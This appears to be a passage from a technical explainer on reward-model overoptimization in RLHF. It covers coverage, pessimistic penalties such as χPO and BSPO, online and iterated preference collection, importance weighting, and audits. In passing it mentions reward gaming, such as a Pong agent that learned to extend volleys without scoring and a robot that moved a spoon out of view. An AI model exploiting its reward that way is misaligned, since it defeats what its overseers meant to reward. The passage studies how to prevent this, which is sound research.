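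Their reinforcement learning runs needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same gold reward, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. A KL penalty limited how far the policy moved, as ending training early would have, but did not raise the gold reward reached at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

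### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but could not fit a clean law for the amount. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can raise the average reward by more than

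$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $m=2pM$ suit the prompt. The best of $m$ normal draws exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, the limit is 4.2 standard deviations, and doubling the comparisons raises it by only 4%. The formula also suggests that optimizing beyond a budget, here about 8.7 nats, cannot raise the limit.

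To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each trained model, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% and fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. The results therefore support steeply diminishing returns more clearly than the exact formula, though the tests on the larger models did favor $\sqrt{\log M}$.

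The theory also leaves out generalization between responses, which is what makes reward models useful. Its rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about any response outside it. In the experiment, the test prompts were new, so the entire gain came from features that the test responses shared with the training responses. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, 300 comparisons at a time. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so the curve reflects the variety of prompts as well as the number of labels. No human supplied labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training a new one.

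### From average error to the error of a policy

Suppose one response makes up 0.1% of the data, and the reward model overrates it by 3 points but scores everything else correctly. The average squared error is $0.001\times3^2=0.009$, which looks small. But if a policy always gives this response, the reward model overrates that policy by 3 points.

The coverage coefficient connects the two numbers. It is the policy's average density ratio to the data, $C(\pi)$, which equals 1,000 for this policy. If $e$ is the reward model's error after removing any constant for the prompt, then

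$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[|e|\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{C(\pi)\;\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[e^2\big]}.$$

The right-hand side is $\sqrt{1000\times0.009}=3$, so the bound is exact here. A held-out test estimates only the second factor. The first factor depends on the policy, and optimization can make it arbitrarily large unless something constrains it.

This inequality leads to two kinds of guarantee. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average under the reward model, both measured relative to the reference policy. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$, then for any other policy $\pi^*$,

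$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the reward model underrates $\pi^*$, and the second is how much it overrates the policy that training selected. Nobody knows in advance which policy that will be, so the guarantee for plain maximization requires the data to cover every policy training could produce, a condition theorists call *all-policy coverage*.

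### Maximizing a lower estimate

Pessimism removes the second bracket. The engineer computes a lower estimate $L(\pi)$ that, with high probability, is no greater than $J(\pi)$ for any policy, and maximizes $L$ instead of $\hat J$. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)-L(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*).$$

The first step holds because $L$ does not overrate $\hat\pi$, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower estimate. The final bound depends only on how uncertain the estimate is for $\pi^*$. This is a *single-policy* guarantee, because the data need to cover only the policy we compare with. Pessimism therefore guarantees a reward close to that of $\pi^*$ only if the data cover $\pi^*$. If few comparisons bear on $\pi^*$, its lower estimate is far below its true reward, and the guarantee allows $\hat\pi$ to be much worse than $\pi^*$.

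In the example with 21 responses, a simple lower estimate is the score minus two standard errors.

| Response | Wins | Score | Standard error | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 292 of 400 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| A lucky response | 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 1.12 | −0.85 |

Maximizing the score picks the lucky response, while maximizing the lower estimate picks A. The standard error is a rough guide with only five answers, but an exact calculation also picks A. Even a response that wins all five comparisons has a lower 95% confidence limit of about −0.1.

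For language models, Huang and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee of the form

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the method can choose from, and $1-\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee holds. In the all-policy version, the largest coefficient of any policy replaces $C(\pi^*)$. If a good policy has a coefficient of 2 and the worst-covered policy has one of 10,000, the all-policy guarantee requires 5,000 times as many comparisons. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1 when it generated the data, so the single-policy guarantee also ensures that training never makes the system much worse than it was at the start.

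Like the earlier bounds, this one is very loose when rewards range widely, because of a factor that $\lesssim$ omits. The guarantee also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee when preferences can form cycles.

### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

Computing a lower estimate for every possible policy is impractical for a language model. Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can approximate this estimate, but it misses errors that all the models share. The usual alternative is to penalize distance from the reference policy, and the result depends on how that distance is measured.

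The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while the coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself. Suppose the reference policy gives a particular response once in a million times, and a new policy gives it 10% of the time and makes every other response 10% less likely. The new policy's KL divergence is only about 1.1 nats, less than that of best-of-16 selection, but its coverage coefficient is about 10,000, compared with 8.3 for best-of-16 selection. The KL penalty is therefore smaller for the new policy, although an error on the rare response would do far more damage than under best-of-16 selection.

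Huang and colleagues propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals $(C(\pi)-1)/2$ in their definition, so it penalizes exactly the quantity that turns average error into policy error. If rewards range over one point and the penalty's weight is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as before, compared with at most 11 times under a chi-squared penalty of the same weight.

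Their algorithm, χPO, builds this penalty into DPO by replacing the logarithm of the density ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that the resulting policy maximizes its own implicit reward minus a chi-squared and a KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty provides the pessimism, and the KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires.

They illustrate the difference with an example that has four kinds of response. In the version for 100 comparisons, the reference policy gives a decent response 50% of the time, a poor one 49% of the time, and each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time. The decent response is worth 0.5 and the poor one 0. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, and the reward model has to learn which is which. There is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in any of the 100 comparisons. If neither does,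 the data fit both possibilities equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one.

Suppose it does, and the penalty's weight is 0.1. The best policy under a KL penalty gives the worthless rare response 60% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.20. Under the combined penalty, the best policy gives that response 3% of the time and earns 0.47, close to the 0.5 from always giving the decent response. With the best weight for each penalty, the KL policy still earns about 0.08 less than always giving the decent response, while the combined policy earns about 0.02 less. Tuning the KL penalty can't remove the loss because a weak penalty lets the wrong score steer the policy, and a strong one makes it give too many poor responses.

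Huang and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Penalty weight | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

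At the usual setting, in the first row, the two methods perform almost equally well. χPO does better when training is long or the penalty is weak, but even χPO declined after four passes at the higher weight. The best weight depends on the coverage of the policy we want to match, which nobody knows beforehand, so an engineer still has to tune it. The experiment used one task and one small model.

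### Penalizing only what the data do not support

Both penalties discourage any movement away from the reference policy, even toward responses that the comparisons cover well. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead measure departures from the reward model's training data. They give the reward model a second output that predicts the next token of the responses in that data. A token is *supported* if its predicted probability is above zero. A language model gives every token a positive probability, so in practice the cutoff has to be a small positive number instead of zero.

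Reinforcement learning uses a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from each point in a response. BSPO assigns the lowest possible value to any step that uses an unsupported token and calculates the value of other steps as usual. The policy therefore learns to avoid unsupported tokens but can otherwise move as far from the reference policy as the reward justifies. Dai and colleagues prove that, in the idealized version, training improves the policy until it reaches the one with the highest expected reward, as measured by the reward model, among policies that use only supported tokens.

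To check that support matters, the researchers paired responses produced during training with the starting policy's responses. The reward model agreed with a gold reward model on 75.9% of pairs when the response from training was fully supported, about the same as on its ordinary test set. When that response contained an unsupported token, agreement fell to 58.1%. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so they probably also came from more heavily optimized policies, which may explain part of the gap.

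The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising and finished highest at every reward model size. With most of the five alternatives, which included a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble, the gold reward eventually fell as the learned reward rose. BSPO also avoided this decline at KL divergences where KL-penalized policies had already deteriorated. These results are consistent with the view that a policy's distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of its distance from the comparison data.

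Support for each token is a weak form of coverage, as is the presence of a response in the data. In the earlier example, where only A–B and C–D were compared, all four responses would pass the check, although those comparisons don't determine how B ranks against C. Dai and colleagues also note that a new prompt may have no supported response at all, and they caution that a gold reward model is more consistent than people are.

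### Fresh samples without fresh labels

*The Importance of Online Data*, by Song, Swamy and colleagues, shows that DPO's KL penalty may not take effect when all the training responses come from a fixed dataset, even though DPO's loss is derived from the same KL-penalized objective as RLHF.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C, and raters compare A with B. A new policy gives A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other. Both fell by a tenth, so the loss is the same as for the reference policy, even though the new policy's KL divergence from it is infinite because the reference policy never gives C. Song and colleagues prove that DPO therefore needs what they call global coverage, in which the data include every response a policy might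 give, with a limit on the density ratio.

Methods that sample from the current policy can detect the problem because, once the policy writes C, the training algorithm can compare C's probability under the current and reference policies and apply the penalty. No rater has to judge the new samples, and the reward model stays the same. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy under a penalty with weight $\beta$ has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$ from the reference policy. The data then need to cover only policies within that divergence.

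This weaker requirement can still be hard to meet. If the reference policy gives C once in a million times instead of never, the new policy is the one from the earlier calculation, with a divergence of 1.1 nats and a coverage coefficient of 10,000. Sampling would detect C, but a KL penalty would discourage it only slightly. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can be close to the reference in KL divergence and still have an enormous density ratio, and they conjecture that methods with a KL penalty cannot achieve a single-policy guarantee.

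Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabeled samples to DPO. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still did worse than ordinary RLHF with a separate reward model. The researchers suggest that the separate model may generalize better, a possibility their theory does not cover.

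Engineers have often noticed that DPO lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses, which means that probability must be moving to responses outside the data. Song and colleagues prove in the same paper that this can be right. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the comparisons determine the weights, DPO can raise the probability of the best response even though the dataset doesn't contain it. In the example by Huang and colleagues, the same pattern is a symptom of overoptimization, because the probability moves to a worthless response. Falling probabilities therefore don't show whether the extrapolation is good, which depends on whether the comparisons constrain the features of the responses that gain probability.

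### What restraint gives up

A stronger penalty in one stage of training does not necessarily make the next stage safer. Sahoo and colleagues took the three policies described earlier, which they had trained with different penalty weights, and optimized each against an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of damage was 31 for the weakest penalty, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the strongest, a result they call a paradox of pessimism. The evidence is thin because there were only three settings, and the penalty weight also affected the second stage, so the first stage may not be responsible. The damage measure also counts only the moments when the learned reward, after rescaling, was higher than the true reward, and it was usually lower. Sahoo and colleagues argue that strong penalties make a policy's responses less varied, but the variety of the three policies was almost identical at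 the start of the second stage, and a derivation in their own appendix implies the opposite effect.

A more certain drawback of restraint is that it rules out good behavior along with bad. Most of the Atari policies described earlier outscored the best demonstration, and a strict penalty for leaving the demonstrations would have prevented much of their success. A penalty based only on density ratios cannot distinguish these successes from the behavior of the robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's head, since both are absent from the data.

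A lower estimate based on features can permit some of this behavior. In the example of 104 comparisons, subtracting two standard deviations still leaves a lead of 1.4 points for a response with three more facts than its rival. For a response three units longer than its rival, the same subtraction turns a lead into a deficit of 2.9 points. A pessimistic engineer could use the first response even if no response in the data had so many facts, but would reject the second. However, if each extra fact adds less value outside the data than within it, the lower estimate is too high there, and optimization will find responses whose estimates are too high.

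Without such features, a pessimistic method has to reject responses that raters have rarely compared. Suppose one of the 20 rarely compared responses in the opening example is really worth 2 points, twice as much as A. Even winning all of five comparisons would not raise its lower estimate above A's, which is 0.77. It would need about 25 comparisons for its lower estimate to typically exceed A's.

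## Renewing the comparisons as the policy changes

An engineer can ask raters about a response they have rarely compared instead of avoiding it. This also works during training. As the policy starts to produce new behavior, raters compare samples of it, so what the comparisons cover shifts with the policy.

### Labels collected before training

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one experiment they collected them all at the beginning, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and the policies performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same volley going indefinitely. This is probably because an untrained agent loses many points and wins few, so the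 early clips contained few examples of winning points.

Language models also move far from their starting point during training. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite an RLHF run in which the average density ratio between the trained and initial policies exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. They conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to cover the policy that training is meant to find. Shared features can make coverage better than this ratio suggests.

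### The loop and its choices

The usual remedy is a loop in which the current policy generates pairs of responses, raters compare them, the engineer retrains the reward model, and the policy trains on the new scores. Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel and asked for labels at a rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so the second million steps of training received as many labels as the third and fourth million together. This schedule gives the policy a reasonable reward early on and still leaves labels for the situations it reaches later.

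Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested other choices over four rounds. They trained each new reward model on the latest comparisons only, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or on all comparisons collected so far. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. Training on all the comparisons gave by far the highest gold reward, but it takes more compute each round.

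Old comparisons remain useful because they show behavior that the policy no longer produces. If the policy stops insulting users after the first round, the second round's pairs contain no insults. A reward model trained only on those pairs might score insults highly, and the policy could start insulting users again.

Some new responses must also be compared with old ones. Otherwise the comparison graph splits into separate pieces, as in the example where only A–B and C–D are compared.

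Wolf and colleagues also varied where each round of policy training started. Restarting from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The gains shrank for most methods after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

### How coverage improves from round to round

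In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain why fresh samples can be more useful than old ones. They study DPO in rounds, in each of which the current policy generates $n$ pairs, raters label them, and DPO fits the next policy to that batch alone. The target is the best policy under a KL penalty.

Their theorem assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the target policy's responses vary in every feature. Let $r_k$ bound the distance between the current policy's weights and the target's after $k$ rounds. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance $r$ of it. This is 1 at distance zero and at most $e^{2r}$. Leaving out logarithms, the bound for the next round is

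$$r_{k+1}^2=\frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k),$$

where $A$ collects the other constants. A better policy generates more informative pairs, which in turn lead to a better policy.

Suppose the initial distance is 3, $C(r)=e^{2r}$, $A/n=0.01$, and the bounds are exact. The table compares collecting fresh batches with drawing the same number of comparisons entirely from the initial policy.

| Batches labeled | Distance, fresh batches | Distance, initial policy only |
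|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Sampling only from the initial policy would take about 315 batches to get as close as five batches sampled from the updated policy each round. But if each batch were a quarter of the size, the bound after the first round would be 4.0, which is worse than the starting distance. The theorem guarantees progress only if the batches are large enough, so splitting a labeling budget into many tiny rounds can lose the guarantee.

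For rewards in a limited range, and ignoring constants and most logarithms, the total number of comparisons needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target is

$$\text{fixed data: }\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{fresh data: }\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

where $R$ is the initial distance. The first is a lower bound for any method that uses only the initial policy's pairs, in the worst case. With fresh data, poor initial coverage no longer multiplies the cost of precision. Kim and colleagues suggest using larger batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

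Fresh sampling does not remove $C(R)$ altogether. If the initial policy gives the best response once in a million times, the first batch will probably not contain it for raters to reward. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) makes the related point that the number of samples earlier online methods need grows exponentially with the range of the reward.

Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to keep the largest prediction variance low. In theory, the method then no longer depends on initial coverage and needs only two rounds. However, the engineer has to compute the distribution over all possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for a language model.

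Their experiments support renewing the comparisons, but not the exact rates. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from a learned reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, the starting policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0%. Three passes over a fixed set of pairs raised it to 41.3%, while three rounds of fresh pairs raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. On Reddit summaries, DPO stopped improving and then declined after the first pass over fixed data, but did much better with fresh data over five rounds.

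The fresh-data runs also received new labels in every round. On the summaries, this gave them five times as many labels as the fixed-data runs, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of better samples from that of more labels. Fresh responses also extend coverage only if their labels are trustworthy, because when a learned model supplies the labels, the policy converges to that model's preferences, including its errors.

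### Broadening the data near the policy

A policy's own samples can be too similar to one another. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that fitting the reward model only to the preferences already observed risks overfitting and stopping too early. However, Oh and colleagues found that random pairs from the current policy did about as well as actively chosen ones, so extra exploration is not always worth the effort.

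The case for exploration is stronger in control, where a small change in the policy can lead to a state that appears in no clip. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward models reliably scored trajectories similar to their training data but scored unfamiliar ones less reliably. Errors close to the current policy do the most immediate damage because the next update depends on the scores there.

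Their method, PPE, sends the agent into nearby regions it has rarely sampled. It also selects a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories for raters to compare, so that the reward model learns about new behavior without losing accuracy on the old. On continuous control tasks, PPE made better use of both the preference labels and the agent's experience than the methods it was compared with.

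*SENIOR* (2025) also steers exploration, but toward states that people seem to like. It estimates how densely each state appears in the preference data and in the agent's recent experience, and gives a bonus based on the ratio

$$g(s)=\frac{\text{density in the preference data}}{\text{density in recent experience}}.$$

If two states both have a preference density of 0.3, but the agent's visitation density is 0.1 for the first and 0.6 for the second, the ratios of preference density to visitation density are 3 and 0.5. The agent therefore gets a larger bonus for the first state, and the bonus fades as training continues.

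Both methods require the agent to carry out the behavior before raters can judge it. If the behavior is a car crash or a fall, constructing the query in an environment model is safer.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Collecting new human labels is slow and expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead adapts the reward model to the current policy by reweighting the old comparisons.

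Their starting point is that ordinary reward modeling is *inconsistent*, meaning that even unlimited data do not lead to the right answer. The right answer here is the reward function that best predicts raters' choices on the current policy's responses, but training finds the one that best predicts their choices on the initial policy's responses. The two can differ when the model is too simple to represent the true reward everywhere.

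Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying the loss on each comparison by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_0(y^-\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ the initial one. Pairs that the current policy would often produce count more, and pairs that it would rarely produce count less.

Suppose short, medium and long responses are truly worth 0, 1 and 0, but the reward model can only add a fixed amount for each step up in length. The initial policy writes short responses 50% of the time, medium ones 40% and long ones 10%. After some training, the shares are 10%, 40% and 50%. Of 1,000 original comparisons, about 420 involve two responses of the same length and don't affect the fit. The rest are:

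| Pair | Comparisons | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 400 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Medium and long | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Short and long | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Without weights, the best fit adds 0.34 for each step up in length, so training keeps pushing the policy toward long responses. With weights, the best fit subtracts 0.34, and the policy moves back toward medium ones. The weighted model wrongly scores short responses above medium ones, but this error matters little while the policy rarely produces short ones. If the policy changes again, the engineer has to recalculate the weights.

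The correction makes the estimate noisier because 80 answers now count as 400. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight.

The first test of the method used a two-dimensional task with a very small reward model. With ordinary training, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's samples fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with full importance weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages.

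They then trained language models, using a gold reward model for the labels and the final judgments. The table gives win rates against reference responses. "Corrected" means three stages of training, with the reward model retrained between stages.

| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | DPO | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
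| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for the chatbot. Only the first row is an average over several runs. In that setting, the correction added about 19% to total training time.

The weights may explain little of this improvement. Full weights for long responses vary enormously, so the researchers flattened them by capping them at 10 and raising them to the power 0.001. A comparison can then gain at most 0.3% in weight, and a pair that has become $e^{50}$ times less likely still counts about 95% as much as before. Flattening the weights less gave similar or slightly worse results.

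The method also computes the KL penalty relative to the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a single run with Pythia 1B, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The researchers did not report a run that retrained the reward model without weights, so the remaining gain could come partly from retraining itself.

Moving the reference point is also risky because it weakens the penalty over successive rounds. If the reward stays the same, three rounds with a penalty weight of 0.1 lead to the same policy as one round with a weight of 0.033. Kim and colleagues found that the win rate of REBEL, which resets the reference every round, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. When they subtracted the reward that the policy had already absorbed, the win rate kept rising and reached 44.1%.

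### When the data contain nothing to reweight

Suppose the initial policy had written no long responses in the length example. The only informative comparisons would be between short and medium responses. These would all have the same weight, so the weighting wouldn't change the best fit, which adds 1 for each step in length. The model would therefore score long responses a point above medium ones, although they are actually a point worse.

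Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every response a positive probability, so the weights always exist. But if the initial policy gives a response once in a million times, 10,000 comparisons have a 98% chance of not including it. An engineer also can't calculate the weights if people or an unknown model wrote the original responses.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses unlabeled new responses instead. Its method, DIAL, adds a second output, called a critic, that is trained to distinguish the features of old and new responses. The language model learns features that make the two sets hard to distinguish, while the reward output learns from the old comparisons. If good answers in English and Korean end up with similar features, a reward model trained on English preferences can rank Korean answers. On legal questions, DIAL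 raised accuracy on Korean answers from 60% to 68%.

Wu and Choudhury also applied DIAL during reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest responses as the new set after every pass. On prompts where the policy had to decide whether to comply or refuse, the policy trained this way improved faster and did better on a held-out test than one trained with a fixed reward model.

But similar features do not guarantee similar preferences. Suppose the old task is to pick the vegetable from a group of fruits, and the new one is to pick the fruit from a group of vegetables. DIAL could match fruits in one task with vegetables in the other and still learn the rule "not fruit", which is wrong in the new task. In a harder test, moving from fragments of student essays to whole essays, DIAL's scores correlated with human scores at 0.58, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on labeled essays.

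### Deciding when new labels are due

The most direct check is a small audit at regular intervals. The engineer draws, say, 200 random pairs of responses from the current policy, asks raters to compare them, and measures how often the reward model agrees with the raters. A fall in this accuracy can mislead on its own, because a better policy's responses may be closer in quality and harder to rank. The engineer should therefore compare the accuracy with the reward model's average confidence, as in the earlier check on shifted data. If the confidence is 66% and the accuracy is 65%, the pairs are simply close in quality. If the accuracy is far below the confidence, the reward model's scores are no longer reliable for this policy.

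Raters can also compare the current policy with an earlier version. If the reward model predicts that the current policy will win 80% of the time but raters prefer it only 55% of the time, most of the predicted improvement is overoptimization.

Between audits, the cheaper signals covered earlier, such as ensemble disagreement or a rapid rise in lists or length, can show that one is due early, as can falling variety in the responses. For short outputs, the importance weights provide another signal, the effective sample size:

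$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the length example, the 580 informative comparisons are equivalent to about 159 equally weighted ones. If the policy shifts to 80% long, 19% medium and 1% short responses, they are equivalent to about 91. For long responses, the equivalent number drops sharply almost immediately, so it is of little use there.

None of these signals reliably detects an error that all the reward models share, so the audits should continue even when the signals show no problem. After a failed audit, the engineer can add the audited pairs to the training data, collect more like them and retrain the reward model. Resuming policy training from the last policy that passed is safer, since Wolf and colleagues found that later rounds often fail to undo early overoptimization. The next audit needs new pairs, because the reward model has already learned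 from the old ones.
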